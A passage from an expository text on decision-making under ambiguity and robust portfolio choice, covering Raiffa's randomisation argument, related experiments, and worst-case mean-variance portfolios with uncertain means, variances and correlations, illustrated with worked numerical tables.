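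The conflict disappears once the decision maker can randomise over a whole plan and stick to the result. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if her preferences do not fit that theory. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) reports a similar result for asset markets. An ambiguity-averse investor who sees the price before trading may stay out of the market over a wide interval of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. But if she has to use limit orders, which are instructions given in advance to trade at particular prices, her behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an investor with one prior.

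### Does the coin really help?

The coin works as a hedge because the bets on black and on white do badly under different priors. It raises what the maxmin chooser can guarantee from 0.3 to 0.5. Her preference for it is uncertainty aversion, as defined by Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, used this hedge to argue against Ellsberg in 1961. He argued that if a coin can convert the unknown urn into an even chance, there is no reason to prefer an urn with known even odds. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, describes Raiffa's version for the three-colour urn. One package gives the bet on red after heads and the bet on "black or yellow" after tails. The other gives the bet on black after heads and the bet on "red or yellow" after tails. People with the usual preferences prefer each half of the first package to the matching half of the second, yet both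 packages win with probability ½ whichever ball is drawn. Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that Raiffa had either changed the problem or relied on a preference that was not compelling.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, raises three objections to the argument. Ellsberg had already fixed the winning colour when he asked people to choose between the urns, so they could not use a coin to choose it. People may also be unable to commit to the toss. After heads, the decision-maker in the example holds a bet on black worth 0.3 and would rather toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) observe in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that she could go on tossing for ever.

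Saito's remaining objection concerns the order in which the decision maker does the calculation. If she considers each colour of ball in turn, the coin gives her an even chance with either colour, so it is worth 0.5. If she considers each side of the coin in turn, she faces an ambiguous bet worth 0.3 on either side, so the coin is worth only 0.3. Saito regards both views as legitimate, and thinks the second more natural when the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn. The axioms do not settle which view is right, because Anscombe and Aumann's mixtures already combine lotteries state by state, as in the first view.

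For any fixed p, though, she wins half the time whether the toss or the draw comes first. The toss can fail to give her even odds only if p depends on how the coin lands. Someone who filled the urn after seeing the toss could set p to 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, and she would then win only 30 per cent of the time. Grünwald and Dawid exclude this by assuming that nature's choice does not depend on the decision-maker's action. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) allows for a middle case in which nature settles part of the uncertainty before she moves and the rest afterwards, so that randomising removes some of the ambiguity. Raiffa's argument is hard to reject when the urn was sealed before the toss and she can commit to the result.

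Saito leaves the question to the decision-maker's own belief, which he represents by a number δ between 0 and 1. Being free to choose the colour is then worth

0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.3 + 0.2δ.

When she picks the colour, she loses 0.2(1 − δ) to ambiguity compared with a known even chance. When the experimenter picks it, she loses 0.2. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − δ, so we can calculate δ from the two losses. A person with δ = 1 appears indifferent to ambiguity when she can pick the colour, however wide her set of priors.

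Experiments suggest that many people value the hedge, especially once someone has explained it. Kuzmics and colleagues offered subjects a known 49 per cent chance of winning or a bet on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. Some subjects could also have someone else toss a coin to pick the colour, which wins half the time and so beats the known bet. At first, 37 per cent of those offered the coin still took the known bet. Among subjects who had watched short videos about the coin, including one setting out Raiffa's argument, 23 per cent took the known bet and 55 per cent chose the coin. Among subjects without the coin option, 45 per cent took the known bet when they saw no video. Others watched similar videos about an imaginary toss. The share taking the known bet was 27 per cent among those who saw only Raiffa's argument, but 58 per cent among those who also saw a video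 pointing out that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Each group had only 44 to 60 people, so both differences from the 45 per cent could be due to chance.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested the order of events directly with more than 400 subjects. About half preferred a known bag to a slightly better-paid unknown one when they made a single choice. When subjects answered one question for each colour and a die decided which would count, only 25 to 29 per cent chose the known bag both times, apparently because the die served the same purpose as the coin. It made no difference whether the die was rolled before or after the draw. In a follow-up, the effect persisted even when the experimenters filled the unknown bag after the random selection, although it should then have vanished according to Saito's account and Ke and Zhang's. Many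 subjects seem to treat the randomisation as a hedge regardless of its timing.

### Mixing portfolios

An investor can avoid the dispute by mixing portfolios directly. If she puts half her money in each of two assets, she receives the average of their returns in every state, whereas tossing a coin between them would leave her holding only one. She also has no coin toss whose result she could later disregard. Someone allowed to place half-stakes on black and white could likewise turn two ambiguous chances of $100 into a certain $50.

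A weighted average of two portfolios is also a portfolio, so the investor's strategies form a convex set. Her expected return minus a penalty for variance is concave in her holdings and linear in the correlation, which lies in a closed and bounded interval. Sion's minimax theorem requires only one of the two strategy sets to be compact, so it applies without randomisation even if she can borrow and sell short without limit.

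## The worst-case mean-variance criterion

An investor who knows every mean, volatility and correlation chooses the portfolio with the highest expected return minus A/2 times variance, where A is her risk-aversion coefficient. Let m be an asset's expected excess return, its mean less the riskless rate. A share w of her wealth in one risky asset adds wm to her expected return and costs (A/2)w²σ² in variance. The difference is greatest where its slope, m − Aσ²w, is zero, so

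w = m / (Aσ²).

If the excess return is 6 per cent, the volatility is 20 per cent and A = 3, she invests half her wealth. The position is worth as much to her as an extra 1.5 percentage points of riskless return.

With several assets, w and m become lists with one entry per asset, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances. The investor maximises w′m − (A/2)w′Σw, where w′m is the portfolio's expected excess return and w′Σw its variance. Setting the slope for every asset to zero gives m = AΣw, and therefore

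w = Σ⁻¹m / A.

This portfolio is worth S²/(2A), where S = √(m′Σ⁻¹m) is the highest Sharpe ratio any combination of the assets can reach. A affects only how much she invests, so investors with the same beliefs hold risky assets in the same proportions.

For two assets with Sharpe ratios S₁ and S₂ and a known correlation ρ, the formula gives

w₁ = (S₁ − ρS₂) / (Aσ₁(1 − ρ²)),

and w₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Suppose both assets have an excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.9. With A = 3, she puts 26 per cent of her wealth in each. If her estimate for the first asset rises to 8 per cent, she puts 114 per cent in that asset and sells the other short for 53 per cent. Yet this revision is only half the 4-point standard error on a mean estimated from 25 years of data. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026)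 cites a finding by Chopra and Ziemba that errors in means cost a mean-variance investor roughly ten times as much as comparable errors in variances.

An investor who knows the parameters can achieve at most S²/(2A), so the least favourable parameters are those with the lowest S. The mean-variance criterion is linear in the means, variances and covariances, so the minimax theorem applies when these range over a closed, bounded and convex set. The investor then holds the ordinary portfolio for the least favourable parameters, because it is the only best reply to them.

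### When the criterion is maxmin expected utility

Suppose the investor has the exponential utility function u(x) = −exp(−Ax), where x is the return on her wealth. If x is normally distributed with mean M and variance V, her expected utility is

−exp(−A(M − (A/2)V)).

If returns are jointly normal under every prior, expected utility rises with M − (A/2)V, so the prior that gives the lowest mean-variance value also gives the lowest expected utility. The worst-case mean-variance criterion therefore ranks portfolios exactly as maxmin expected utility does. The convex set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also contains mixtures of these normal distributions, which are not normal, but including them does not lower the minimum expected utility.

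*The Ambiguity Premium vs. the Risk Premium under Limited Market Participation* (Ui, 2010) uses this combination, with a known variance and a mean that lies in an interval. *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) gives normal distributions whose mean and variance lie within known bounds as a typical set of priors.

The equivalence fails when returns are not normal, because the criterion uses only the mean and variance of a distribution. Consider an investment that gains 1 per cent with probability 0.99 and loses 99.5 per cent otherwise, and a second that loses 1 per cent with probability 0.99 and gains 99.5 per cent otherwise. Both have a mean of about zero and a volatility of 10 per cent, so with A = 3 the criterion values each at −1.5 per cent. An investor with exponential utility would consider the first as bad as a certain loss of 4.9 per cent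 and the second as bad as a certain loss of 0.7 per cent. The criterion can even rank one portfolio above another that always pays more. The maxmin axioms do not support such choices, so without normal returns the criterion can be justified only by its convenience or its accuracy as an approximation. It is accurate for small risks, where mean and variance determine most of the expected utility under any smooth utility function.

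### An uncertain variance

Suppose the investor knows that an asset's excess return is 6 per cent but knows only that its volatility is between 15 and 25 per cent. The Sharpe ratio is lowest at 25 per cent, so she invests 0.06/(3 × 0.0625), or 32 per cent of her wealth. The highest variance is also the worst case for a short position, because the variance penalty depends on w². She therefore behaves like an investor who is sure that the volatility is 25 per cent, and she takes a position in the asset unless its excess return is zero.

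She loses little by being this cautious. If the volatility turns out to be 20 per cent, her 32 per cent holding is worth about 0.2 percentage points less to her than the best holding of 50 per cent. In Ismail and Pham's continuous-time model, the volatility can change from moment to moment within its range, but the worst case is still a constant volatility at the top of the range.

### An uncertain mean

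Now let the volatility be known, and let the mean excess return lie within e of an estimate m̂. If the investor holds the asset, the worst mean is m̂ − e. If she sells it short, the worst is m̂ + e. In either case she loses e for each unit of her position, so the criterion becomes

wm̂ − e|w| − (A/2)σ²w².

The best holding is (m̂ − e)/(Aσ²) when m̂ is above e, and (m̂ + e)/(Aσ²) when m̂ is below −e. When m̂ is between −e and e, the interval contains zero and she holds nothing. The table uses a volatility of 20 per cent, A = 3 and e = 4 percentage points.

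| Estimated excess return | Range of the mean | Holding if the estimate is exact | Worst-case holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% to 14% | 83% | 50% |
| 6% | 2% to 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 3% | −1% to 7% | 25% | 0 |
| −2% | −6% to 2% | −17% | 0 |
| −6% | −10% to −2% | −50% | −17% |

In the third row, the worst mean is −1 per cent for a buyer and 7 per cent for a short seller. The least favourable mean is zero, which lies inside the interval, because an investor who knew that the mean was zero could gain nothing by buying the asset or selling it short.

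Risk aversion alone doesn't keep an investor out of the market. If she knows that the expected excess return is positive, she buys at least a little, however high A is, because the penalty for variance shrinks with the square of the position. The penalty for an uncertain mean shrinks only in proportion to the position. In the example above, with a holding of 1 per cent of her wealth and an estimated mean of 3 per cent, the expected gain is 0.03 percentage points. This exceeds the variance penalty of 0.0006 points but not the penalty of 0.04 points for the uncertain mean.

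Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved a similar result in terms of prices, using probabilities that need not add up to one. Suppose an asset pays $100 in a boom and nothing otherwise, the riskless rate is zero, and the probability of a boom is between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin investor with no other risks buys only below $40, sells short only above $60, and takes no position in between. An expected-utility investor who puts the probability at 0.5 takes no position only at exactly $50.

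The result depends on what else the investor owns. If her salary rises and falls with the asset, the formula applies to her total exposure. When the interval for the mean contains zero, she avoids the ambiguity by selling enough of the asset short to cancel the exposure from her salary.

In *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007) take the set of priors from a confidence interval around the estimated expected returns. If e is z standard errors, the investor buys the asset only when its estimated excess return is more than z standard errors above zero. With 25 years of data, the asset's estimated excess return of 6 per cent is 1.5 standard errors above zero. She therefore invests 17 per cent of her wealth in it if she allows for one standard error, and nothing if she uses a 95 per cent interval.

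Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, applies the same rule to the US stock market for an investor with logarithmic utility. With a 95 per cent interval for the mean, estimated from returns between 1926 and 2026, she invests as though she were certain of the mean but had a relative risk aversion of 1.76 instead of 1. If the Sharpe ratio were the same but she had 18.66 years of data or less, she would own no stock.

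Staying out does not require normal returns or a particular utility function. Aboussalah also considers a one-period market with finitely many states, in which the investor treats every distribution within a given statistical distance of her reference model as possible. She holds no risky asset exactly when, under one of these distributions, every asset's expected return equals the riskless rate. This condition corresponds to an interval that contains zero, and it applies to every smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function.

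When some investors stay out, the others have to hold all the shares, and this affects the return that the market must offer. Easley and O'Hara (2009), in *Ambiguity and Nonparticipation*, model such a market, and Ui works out when the expected excess return rises and when it falls. Suppose it would be 3 per cent if nobody had doubts. With doubts, each investor's demand is proportional to the expected excess return minus the amount by which her lowest mean falls short of the true one. Two equally large groups of investors then give these results:

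| Shortfall in each group | Expected excess return | Who holds shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 points | 5% | Both groups |
| 2 and 6 points | 7% | Both groups |
| 0 and 8 points | 6% | The first group only |

The expected excess return rises from the first row to the third and falls from the second to the third. In both cases the part of the return that compensates for risk doubles from 3 to 6 points, because half as many investors bear all the risk. The part that compensates for ambiguity is the average shortfall among shareholders, so it falls to zero, from 2 points in the first row or 4 in the second. According to Ui, when investors have no private information, the return falls if the average doubt of all investors does not rise, and rises if the average doubt of those who remain does not fall.

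### Ellipsoids around several means

With several assets, separate intervals for the means form a box. The box includes the case in which every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at once. An ellipsoid of radius d around the estimates excludes that case by limiting the errors jointly:

(m − m̂)′Σ⁻¹(m − m̂) ≤ d².

If the assets are uncorrelated, the left side is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the asset's variance. With d = 0.2 and volatilities of 20 per cent, one estimated mean can be off by 4 percentage points only if all the others are exact.

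Let s = √(w′Σw) be the volatility of a portfolio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error in the means can lower the portfolio's expected return by at most ds, and the error −dΣw/s lowers it by exactly that much. The criterion is therefore

w′m̂ − ds − (A/2)s².

Among portfolios with volatility s, the highest estimated excess return is Ss, where S is now the best Sharpe ratio at the estimated means. The portfolio that reaches it is proportional to Σ⁻¹m̂. The investor has only to choose s, and (S − d)s − (A/2)s² is greatest at s = (S − d)/A, or at zero if d exceeds S. Without doubt about the means she would choose S/A. Her portfolio is therefore

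w = max(0, 1 − d/S) · Σ⁻¹m̂ / A.

The ellipsoid multiplies every holding by the same factor. Two assets with estimated excess returns of 6 per cent, volatilities of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5 can be combined to give a Sharpe ratio of at most 0.35. With A = 3 and no doubt about the means (d = 0), the investor puts a third of her wealth in each asset. With d = 0.2, the factor is 0.42 and she puts 14 per cent in each. The least favourable mean for each asset is 2.5 per cent, which is the 6 per cent estimate multiplied by the same factor.

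In this market she invests like someone who trusts the estimates and has a risk-aversion coefficient of 7.1. In a market whose best Sharpe ratio is 0.6, the same d would make her invest like someone with a coefficient of 4.5. So no fixed increase in risk aversion can reproduce her choice in both markets.

*Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?* (2019) sets the size of the ellipsoid by a chi-square confidence level, with as many degrees of freedom as there are assets. With two assets, a 95 per cent confidence level and 25 years of data, d is about 0.49, which exceeds the Sharpe ratio of 0.35, so the investor holds neither asset. With the same estimates, she would need about 50 years of data before she bought anything.

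Because the factor is common to all the assets, the ellipsoid does not change the portfolio's proportions, even when they are extreme. The next table again uses the two assets with a correlation of 0.9.

| Set of means | Holdings when both estimates are 6% | Holdings when the estimates are 8% and 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 26% and 26% | 114% and −53% |
| Ellipsoid with d = 0.2 | 9% and 9% | 60% and −28% |
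| Each mean within 4 points of its estimate | 9% and 9% | 33% and 0 |

Both uncertainty sets allow either mean to be off by up to 4 points. But estimates for two closely correlated assets tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the ellipsoid reflects this by allowing the difference between the means to be off by only 1.8 points. Under the ellipsoid, an estimated difference of 2 points is just enough to justify buying one asset and selling the other. The box allows the difference to be off by 8 points, so the investor takes no short position. The ellipsoid better describes sampling error in a common history of returns, while the box suits doubts with separate sources, such as two analysts' forecasts.

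### Different degrees of doubt

Garlappi and colleagues allow the investor to be more uncertain about some groups of assets than others, and also to be uncertain about the model that generates the returns. Suppose a home fund and a foreign fund are uncorrelated, and each has an estimated excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. With A = 3 and no doubt about the estimated returns, the investor puts half her wealth in each fund. If she thinks the home estimate could be off by up to 2 percentage points and the foreign one by up to 5, she puts 33 per cent in the home fund and 8 per cent in the foreign one. Pham and colleagues show that an investor who trades continuously also stays out of assets whose mean returns are very uncertain.

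An earlier working-paper version of the model contrasts it with the Bayesian approach, in which the investor has one prior over the unknown mean and is neutral towards her uncertainty about it. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the mean excess return is normally distributed around 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Her uncertainty about the mean adds 0.04² to the variance of next year's return, raising it from 0.04 to 0.0416, and her holding falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. The maxmin investor with an interval of one standard error cuts hers to 17 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from her attitude to the uncertainty about the mean, since the Bayesian has the same data and the same risk aversion.

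### Means and volatilities together

*The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor* (Biagini and Pınar, 2016) lets both the means and the covariance matrix be uncertain. For each possible covariance matrix, the means lie in an ellipsoid whose shape depends on that matrix. The investor trades and consumes continuously and has constant relative risk aversion R. Her utility function isn't exponential, but her best portfolio has the same form as before, with R in place of A, because only the mean and variance of the return matter over a very short time.

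For a given portfolio, a higher volatility s increases both ds and (A/2)s², so the worst covariance matrix is the one that maximises the portfolio's variance. With one asset, an estimated excess return of 6 per cent, a volatility between 15 and 25 per cent, d = 0.2 and a risk aversion of 3, the worst volatility is 25 per cent. At that volatility the mean may be up to 5 percentage points below its estimate, so the investor holds 0.01/(3 × 0.0625), or about 5 per cent of her wealth, in the asset. She would hold 17 per cent if she knew that the volatility was 20 per cent, and 32 per cent if she knew the mean but not the volatility. She holds nothing if the ellipsoid for the worst covariance matrix contains an excess return of zero on every asset.

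Biagini and Pınar choose the covariance matrix for which the best achievable Sharpe ratio is lowest, and state that the set of matrices need not be convex. Their saddle point also requires this matrix to maximize the variance of the chosen portfolio, which can fail without convexity. Suppose the correlation between two equally volatile assets is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the second asset has half the Sharpe ratio of the first. The best achievable Sharpe ratio is lower at 0.2, but the best portfolio for 0.2 holds positive amounts of both assets, so its variance is higher at 0.8.

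## Two assets with an uncertain correlation

An investor who is uncertain only about the correlation between two risky assets can solve the worst-case mean-variance problem exactly. Suppose the correlation ρ lies between a and b, with −1 < a < b < 1, and the assets' Sharpe ratios satisfy S₁ > S₂ > 0. Her choice depends on where the interval from a to b lies relative to the quotient S₂/S₁. If the whole interval is below the quotient, she buys both assets. If it is all above the quotient, she buys asset 1 and sells asset 2 short. If the interval contains the quotient, she holds only asset 1.

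Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent, volatilities of 20 per cent and A = 5. The Sharpe ratios are then 0.5 and 0.3, and the quotient is 0.6.

### The worst correlation for a given portfolio

With shares w₁ and w₂ of her wealth in the two assets, the criterion for a given correlation is

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ − (A/2)(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂).

For fixed holdings, this is a straight line in ρ with slope −Aw₁w₂σ₁σ₂. If she owns both assets, the slope is negative and the worst correlation is the upper limit b. If she owns one and shorts the other, the slope is positive and the worst correlation is the lower limit a. If she holds only one asset, the slope is zero and the correlation makes no difference. With two assets, the only correlation-invariant portfolios, meaning those with the same variance for every correlation in the set, are these one-asset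 portfolios and the portfolio that holds neither asset.

Let h be half the width of the interval. The worst-case value of a portfolio is its value at the midpoint of the interval minus

A·h·σ₁σ₂·|w₁w₂|.

This penalty for ambiguity resembles the penalty of e|w| for a mean that may be off by e, but it depends on the product of the holdings, so she can avoid it by holding only one of the assets. Liu and Zeng (2016) draw the same contrast in *Correlation Ambiguity*: an investor with enough doubt about expected returns holds no risky asset, whereas one with enough doubt about correlations holds exactly one.

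### Finding the least favourable correlation

Looking for the least favourable prior first works well here because only the correlation is unknown. The next table gives the best portfolio for an investor who knows the correlation, and what that portfolio is worth to her in extra riskless return.

| Known correlation | Stronger asset | Weaker asset | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 3.40% |
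| 0.2 | 45.8% | 20.8% | 2.92% |
| 0.4 | 45.2% | 11.9% | 2.62% |
| 0.6 | 50.0% | 0 | 2.50% |
| 0.7 | 56.9% | −9.8% | 2.55% |
| 0.9 | 121.1% | −78.9% | 3.68% |
| 0.99 | 1,020% | −980% | 21.6% |

The value is lowest when the correlation is 0.6, the Sharpe quotient. Below 0.6, the investor gains from diversification, and the gain grows as the correlation falls. Above 0.6, she gains from hedging, because a short position in the weaker asset cancels much of the stronger one's risk and gives up less return than the stronger asset earns. Liu and Zeng point out that this gain grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1, because two perfectly correlated assets with different Sharpe ratios would offer an arbitrage. A high correlation is bad for someone who owns both assets, but an investor who knew about it would short the weaker one instead.

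Algebra gives the same result for any two assets with positive Sharpe ratios. The value of the best portfolio is S²/(2A), where

S² = S₁² + (S₂ − ρS₁)²/(1 − ρ²).

The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only when ρ = S₂/S₁. Liu and Zeng differentiate this expression and find that it falls until ρ reaches S₂/S₁ and rises after that. The least favourable correlation is therefore the point of the interval nearest to S₂/S₁. That point is b if the interval lies below S₂/S₁, a if it lies above, and S₂/S₁ itself if the interval contains it.

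### The three solutions

Let w(ρ) be the ordinary mean-variance portfolio for a known correlation ρ, from the two-asset formula given earlier. The investor's choice is then as follows:

- If b < S₂/S₁, she chooses w(b) and owns both assets.
- If a > S₂/S₁, she chooses w(a), owning the stronger asset and shorting the weaker.
- If a ≤ S₂/S₁ ≤ b, she puts m₁/(Aσ₁²) of her wealth in the stronger asset and nothing in the weaker.

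To prove this, it is enough to find a saddle point in each case. The stronger asset's holding in w(ρ) is always positive, because S₁ is greater than S₂ and ρ is less than 1. The weaker asset's holding has the same sign as S₂ − ρS₁.

If b is below the quotient, S₂ − bS₁ is positive, so w(b) is long in both assets and b is its worst correlation. Since w(b) is also the best portfolio for b, the two form a saddle point. If a is above the quotient, S₂ − aS₁ is negative, so w(a) is long one asset and short the other. Its worst correlation is a, so w(a) and a form a saddle point. If the quotient is in the interval, the best portfolio for a correlation equal to the quotient contains only the stronger asset. The correlation doesn't affect that portfolio, so the portfolio and the quotient form a saddle point.

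The solution is unique, because only one portfolio is best for the least favourable correlation.

Three intervals illustrate the three outcomes. The last column shows what an investor would hold if she knew the correlation was the midpoint of the interval.

| Interval | Correlation used | Holdings | Guaranteed value | Holdings if she knew the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 45.2% and 11.9% | 2.62% | 45.8% and 20.8% |
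| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 50% and 0 | 2.50% | 45.8% and 9.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 56.9% and −9.8% | 2.55% | 72.2% and −27.8% |

In each row the uncertainty shrinks the position in the weaker asset, whether that position is long or short. Liu and Zeng prove that the stronger asset's share of the total positions, counting short positions as positive, is at least as large as it would be with any known correlation in the interval.

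Only one correlation in the interval affects her choice. An investor with the interval from 0 to 0.4 would choose the same portfolio if the lower limit were −0.9, even though the midpoint would then be negative. Her holdings change smoothly as the interval changes. If the upper limit rises from 0.4 to 0.59, her holding of the weaker asset falls from 11.9 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and it reaches zero at 0.6.

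The investor accepts ambiguity if doing so raises her worst-case value. With the interval from 0 to 0.4, she could hold only the stronger asset, which is worth 2.50 per cent whatever the correlation. She prefers to hold both assets because that portfolio is worth at least 2.62 per cent, although its exact value depends on the correlation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues show in *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation* that, in general, the investor chooses a correlation-invariant portfolio if and only if it is the best portfolio for some correlation in her set.

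### Why she drops the weaker asset

Liu and Zeng explain the one-asset portfolio by splitting the weaker asset's return into two parts. One part moves with the stronger asset, and its size is given by the regression coefficient β = ρσ₂/σ₁. The other part is uncorrelated with the stronger asset. An investor can get the first part by owning β units of the stronger asset, which earns an excess return of βm₁. The weaker asset's alpha is whatever it earns beyond that:

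α = m₂ − βm₁.

If she knows the correlation, her holdings are

w₂ = α / (Aσ₂²(1 − ρ²)), w₁ = m₁/(Aσ₁²) − βw₂.

The investor buys the weaker asset if alpha is positive and shorts it if alpha is negative. In the example, β equals ρ because the two assets have the same volatility. The weaker asset earns 6 per cent. At a correlation of 0.4, its link with the stronger asset accounts for 4 per cent, so alpha is 2 per cent. At 0.7, the link accounts for 7 per cent, so alpha is −1 per cent. At 0.6, alpha is zero, so the uncorrelated part of the weaker asset's return adds risk but no reward.

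If the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.7, alpha could be anything from −1 to 4 per cent. Suppose the investor already has half her wealth in the stronger asset and considers buying or shorting a little of the weaker one. The worst correlation for buying is 0.7, at which she loses 1 percentage point of return per unit, after allowing for the extra risk. The worst for shorting is 0.2, at which she loses 4 points per unit. Neither trade is worth making, which gives the one-asset solution without the minimax theorem.

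She does not hold the weaker asset alone. The stronger asset's alpha relative to the weaker is σ₁(S₁ − ρS₂), which is positive for every correlation below 1, so if she held only the weaker asset, she would gain by buying some of the stronger.

If the investor knows the correlation, she holds only one asset when that correlation equals the quotient, which Pham and colleagues say rarely happens in practice. They use the quotient to measure how close the two assets' Sharpe ratios are. If the correlation is uncertain, she holds only the stronger asset whenever the quotient lies within the range of correlations she allows for. The five years of monthly returns discussed earlier gave a sample correlation of 0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.67. That interval contains the quotient here, 0.6, so an investor who used it would hold only the stronger asset. If she halved the interval's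 width around its midpoint, to 0.38 to 0.57, she would put 48.7 per cent in the stronger asset and 2.2 per cent in the weaker. With the same sample correlation, it would take nearly 16 years of monthly returns for the full 95 per cent interval to exclude 0.6.

The stronger asset can also be an existing portfolio to which the investor might add a new asset. If she knows the correlation, the usual rule is to add the new asset when its Sharpe ratio is above ρ times the portfolio's. Under the worst-case criterion, she replaces ρ with b for buying and with a for shorting. Suppose the portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and its correlation with an emerging-markets fund is between 0.5 and 0.8. She buys the fund only if its Sharpe ratio is above 0.32 and shorts it only if the ratio is below 0.2. An investor who knew that the correlation was 0.65 would buy above 0.26 and short below it. Jiang and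 colleagues suggest that such uncertainty might keep investors out of emerging markets even when the returns there look attractive.

### What the guarantee costs

The portfolio built for the midpoint of the correlation interval is a natural alternative to the worst-case portfolio. A Bayesian mean-variance investor who considered every correlation in the interval equally likely would also choose it. Because she knows the means, her uncertainty about the correlation adds nothing to a portfolio's overall variance, which equals its variance at the average correlation, the midpoint.

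For the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, the midpoint is 0.45, and the rival portfolio has 45.8 per cent in the stronger asset and 9.4 per cent in the weaker.

| Portfolio | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.45 | Value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 0.45 | 2.79% | 2.57% | 2.36% |
| Stronger asset only | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| Best for the true correlation | 2.92% | 2.57% | 2.55% |

The worst-case portfolio is better by 0.14 percentage points if the correlation is 0.7, and worse by 0.29 points if it is 0.2. The two portfolios are equal at a correlation of about 0.53. An investor who thinks the correlation is probably below that has good reason to hold some of the weaker asset, but the criterion doesn't use probabilities within the interval. The differences are small compared with the 2.50 per cent that the stronger asset alone provides, so either portfolio would be tolerable in this example.

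Liu and Zeng prove that the worst-case portfolio, even when it holds only one asset, has no more variance than the portfolio an investor would choose if she knew the correlation. This is because any optimal mean-variance portfolio has variance S²/A², and the least favourable correlation makes S as low as possible. In the example, holding only the stronger asset gives a volatility of 10 per cent. An investor who knew that the correlation was 0.2 would choose a portfolio with a volatility of 10.8 per cent, because better diversification would encourage her to invest more.

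The comparison is with an investor who knows the true correlation, so it doesn't cover mistakes about the correlation. If the correlation is 0.2 but the investor holds the portfolio built for 0.45, the portfolio's volatility is 9.7 per cent, slightly less than that of the stronger asset alone.

Caution about the correlation can lead an investor to hold less of the riskless asset. Liu and Zeng give an example with A = 1, excess returns of 30 and 50 per cent, and volatilities of 40 and 80 per cent. The Sharpe ratios are 0.75 and 0.625, and the second divided by the first is 0.83. An investor who knows that the correlation is 0.82 holds 181.2 per cent of her wealth in the stronger asset and 3.8 per cent in the weaker, a total of 185.1 per cent. If she knows only that it is between 0.6 and 0.85, she holds 187.5 per cent in the stronger asset and none of the weaker, so she borrows more. The weaker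 asset is twice as volatile, and at a correlation of 0.82 its β is 1.64. Each dollar in it replaces $1.64 in the stronger asset, so dropping it raises the total.

### Portfolio inertia

An investor who holds only the stronger asset does not react to small changes in the prospects of the weaker one. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the quotient stays inside it as long as the weaker asset's excess return is between 2 and 7 per cent. Throughout that range she keeps 50 per cent of her wealth in the stronger asset and none in the weaker.

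| Excess return of asset 2 | Holdings, correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 | Holdings, correlation known to be 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.0% and −5.2% | 59.9% and −21.9% |
| 2% | 50% and 0 | 57.1% and −15.7% |
| 4% | 50% and 0 | 51.4% and −3.1% |
| 6% | 50% and 0 | 45.8% and 9.4% |
| 7% | 50% and 0 | 42.9% and 15.7% |
| 8% | 43.1% and 9.8% | 40.1% and 21.9% |

As the excess return rises from 2 to 7 per cent, an investor who knows the correlation moves from a short position of 15.7 per cent to a long one of the same size, while the ambiguity-averse investor makes no trade. If the return keeps rising, she holds both assets until it reaches about 14.3 per cent. She then drops the original asset, whose Sharpe ratio at that point is 0.7 times that of the other.

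Jiang and colleagues give a general definition of portfolio inertia, in which a range of combinations of Sharpe ratios leads to the same holdings. They show that changes in volatility can also leave the portfolio unchanged. With an excess return of 6 per cent, the volatility of the weaker asset can range from 17.1 to 60 per cent without the investor trading.

The stronger asset has no such range. If its excess return rises from 10 to 12 per cent, she increases her holding of it from 50 to 60 per cent, and the limits for the weaker asset rise to 2.4 and 8.4 per cent. An investor who stays out of a single asset because its mean is uncertain considers only whether that mean could be zero. Doubt about the correlation, by contrast, can keep an investor out of an asset even when she is certain that its expected excess return is positive, because she has a better asset to compare it with.

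Whether inertia helps her depends on how accurate her estimates are. If her estimated means have a standard error of 4 percentage points, many revisions within a range of 5 points are noise, and ignoring them saves trading costs. But the model assumes that she knows the means. If she learned that the weaker asset would earn 7 per cent rather than 2, inertia would mean ignoring good information.

### Uncertain means as well

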